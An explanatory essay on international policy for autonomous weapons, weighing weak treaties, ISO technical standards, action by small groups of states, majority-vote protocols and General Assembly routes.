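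A weak treaty can be worse than having no treaty yet. Governments could cite it as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and if its members decided by consensus, any state that liked the weak version could veto a stronger one. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC have taken the opposite approach to autonomous weapons, regarding an incomplete text as something to build on.

Their case is strongest where one country's restraint depends on another's, as between rival armies. AI models and cheap computing hardware also cross borders easily, as the minicomputers in the Russian drones did.

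Governments have options between a universal treaty and nothing. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that the debate exaggerates the choice between the two, and that policymakers are already considering a range of measures.

Technical standards are one way to reach agreement without unanimity. The International Organization for Standardization claims to work by consensus, but it defines this as the absence of sustained opposition by any important group, which need not mean unanimity. A draft international standard can pass if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A standard could specify how to test a drone's software or what a hospital's system must record, and buyers could write it into their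 contracts. However, companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and a committee of engineers has no authority to decide whether a machine may attack people.

Governments can also act in smaller groups. The EU can require any company selling hiring software in Europe to meet its rules, wherever the company is based. Allied armies could similarly refuse to buy weapons that keep no record of who chose a target. Small groups can act quickly because they leave out the governments most likely to object, but for autonomous weapons, those are often the governments whose behaviour the others most want to change.

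The most ambitious alternative is a treaty on autonomous weapons adopted by majority vote. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the existing convention, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that want negotiations are already a majority. But the article requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus, so a single government could probably still block it.

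Treaty supporters could instead go to the General Assembly or hold their own conference, as the opponents of landmines did, but they would first have to agree among themselves to do so. South Africa wants negotiations on autonomous weapons but warned in September against moving them outside the convention, because that could deepen divisions. Brazil called the convention the best path but insisted that it could not wait indefinitely. If the experts produce a complete text in 2028 and one government refuses to make it binding, the others could take it to the General Assembly for a vote, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did.
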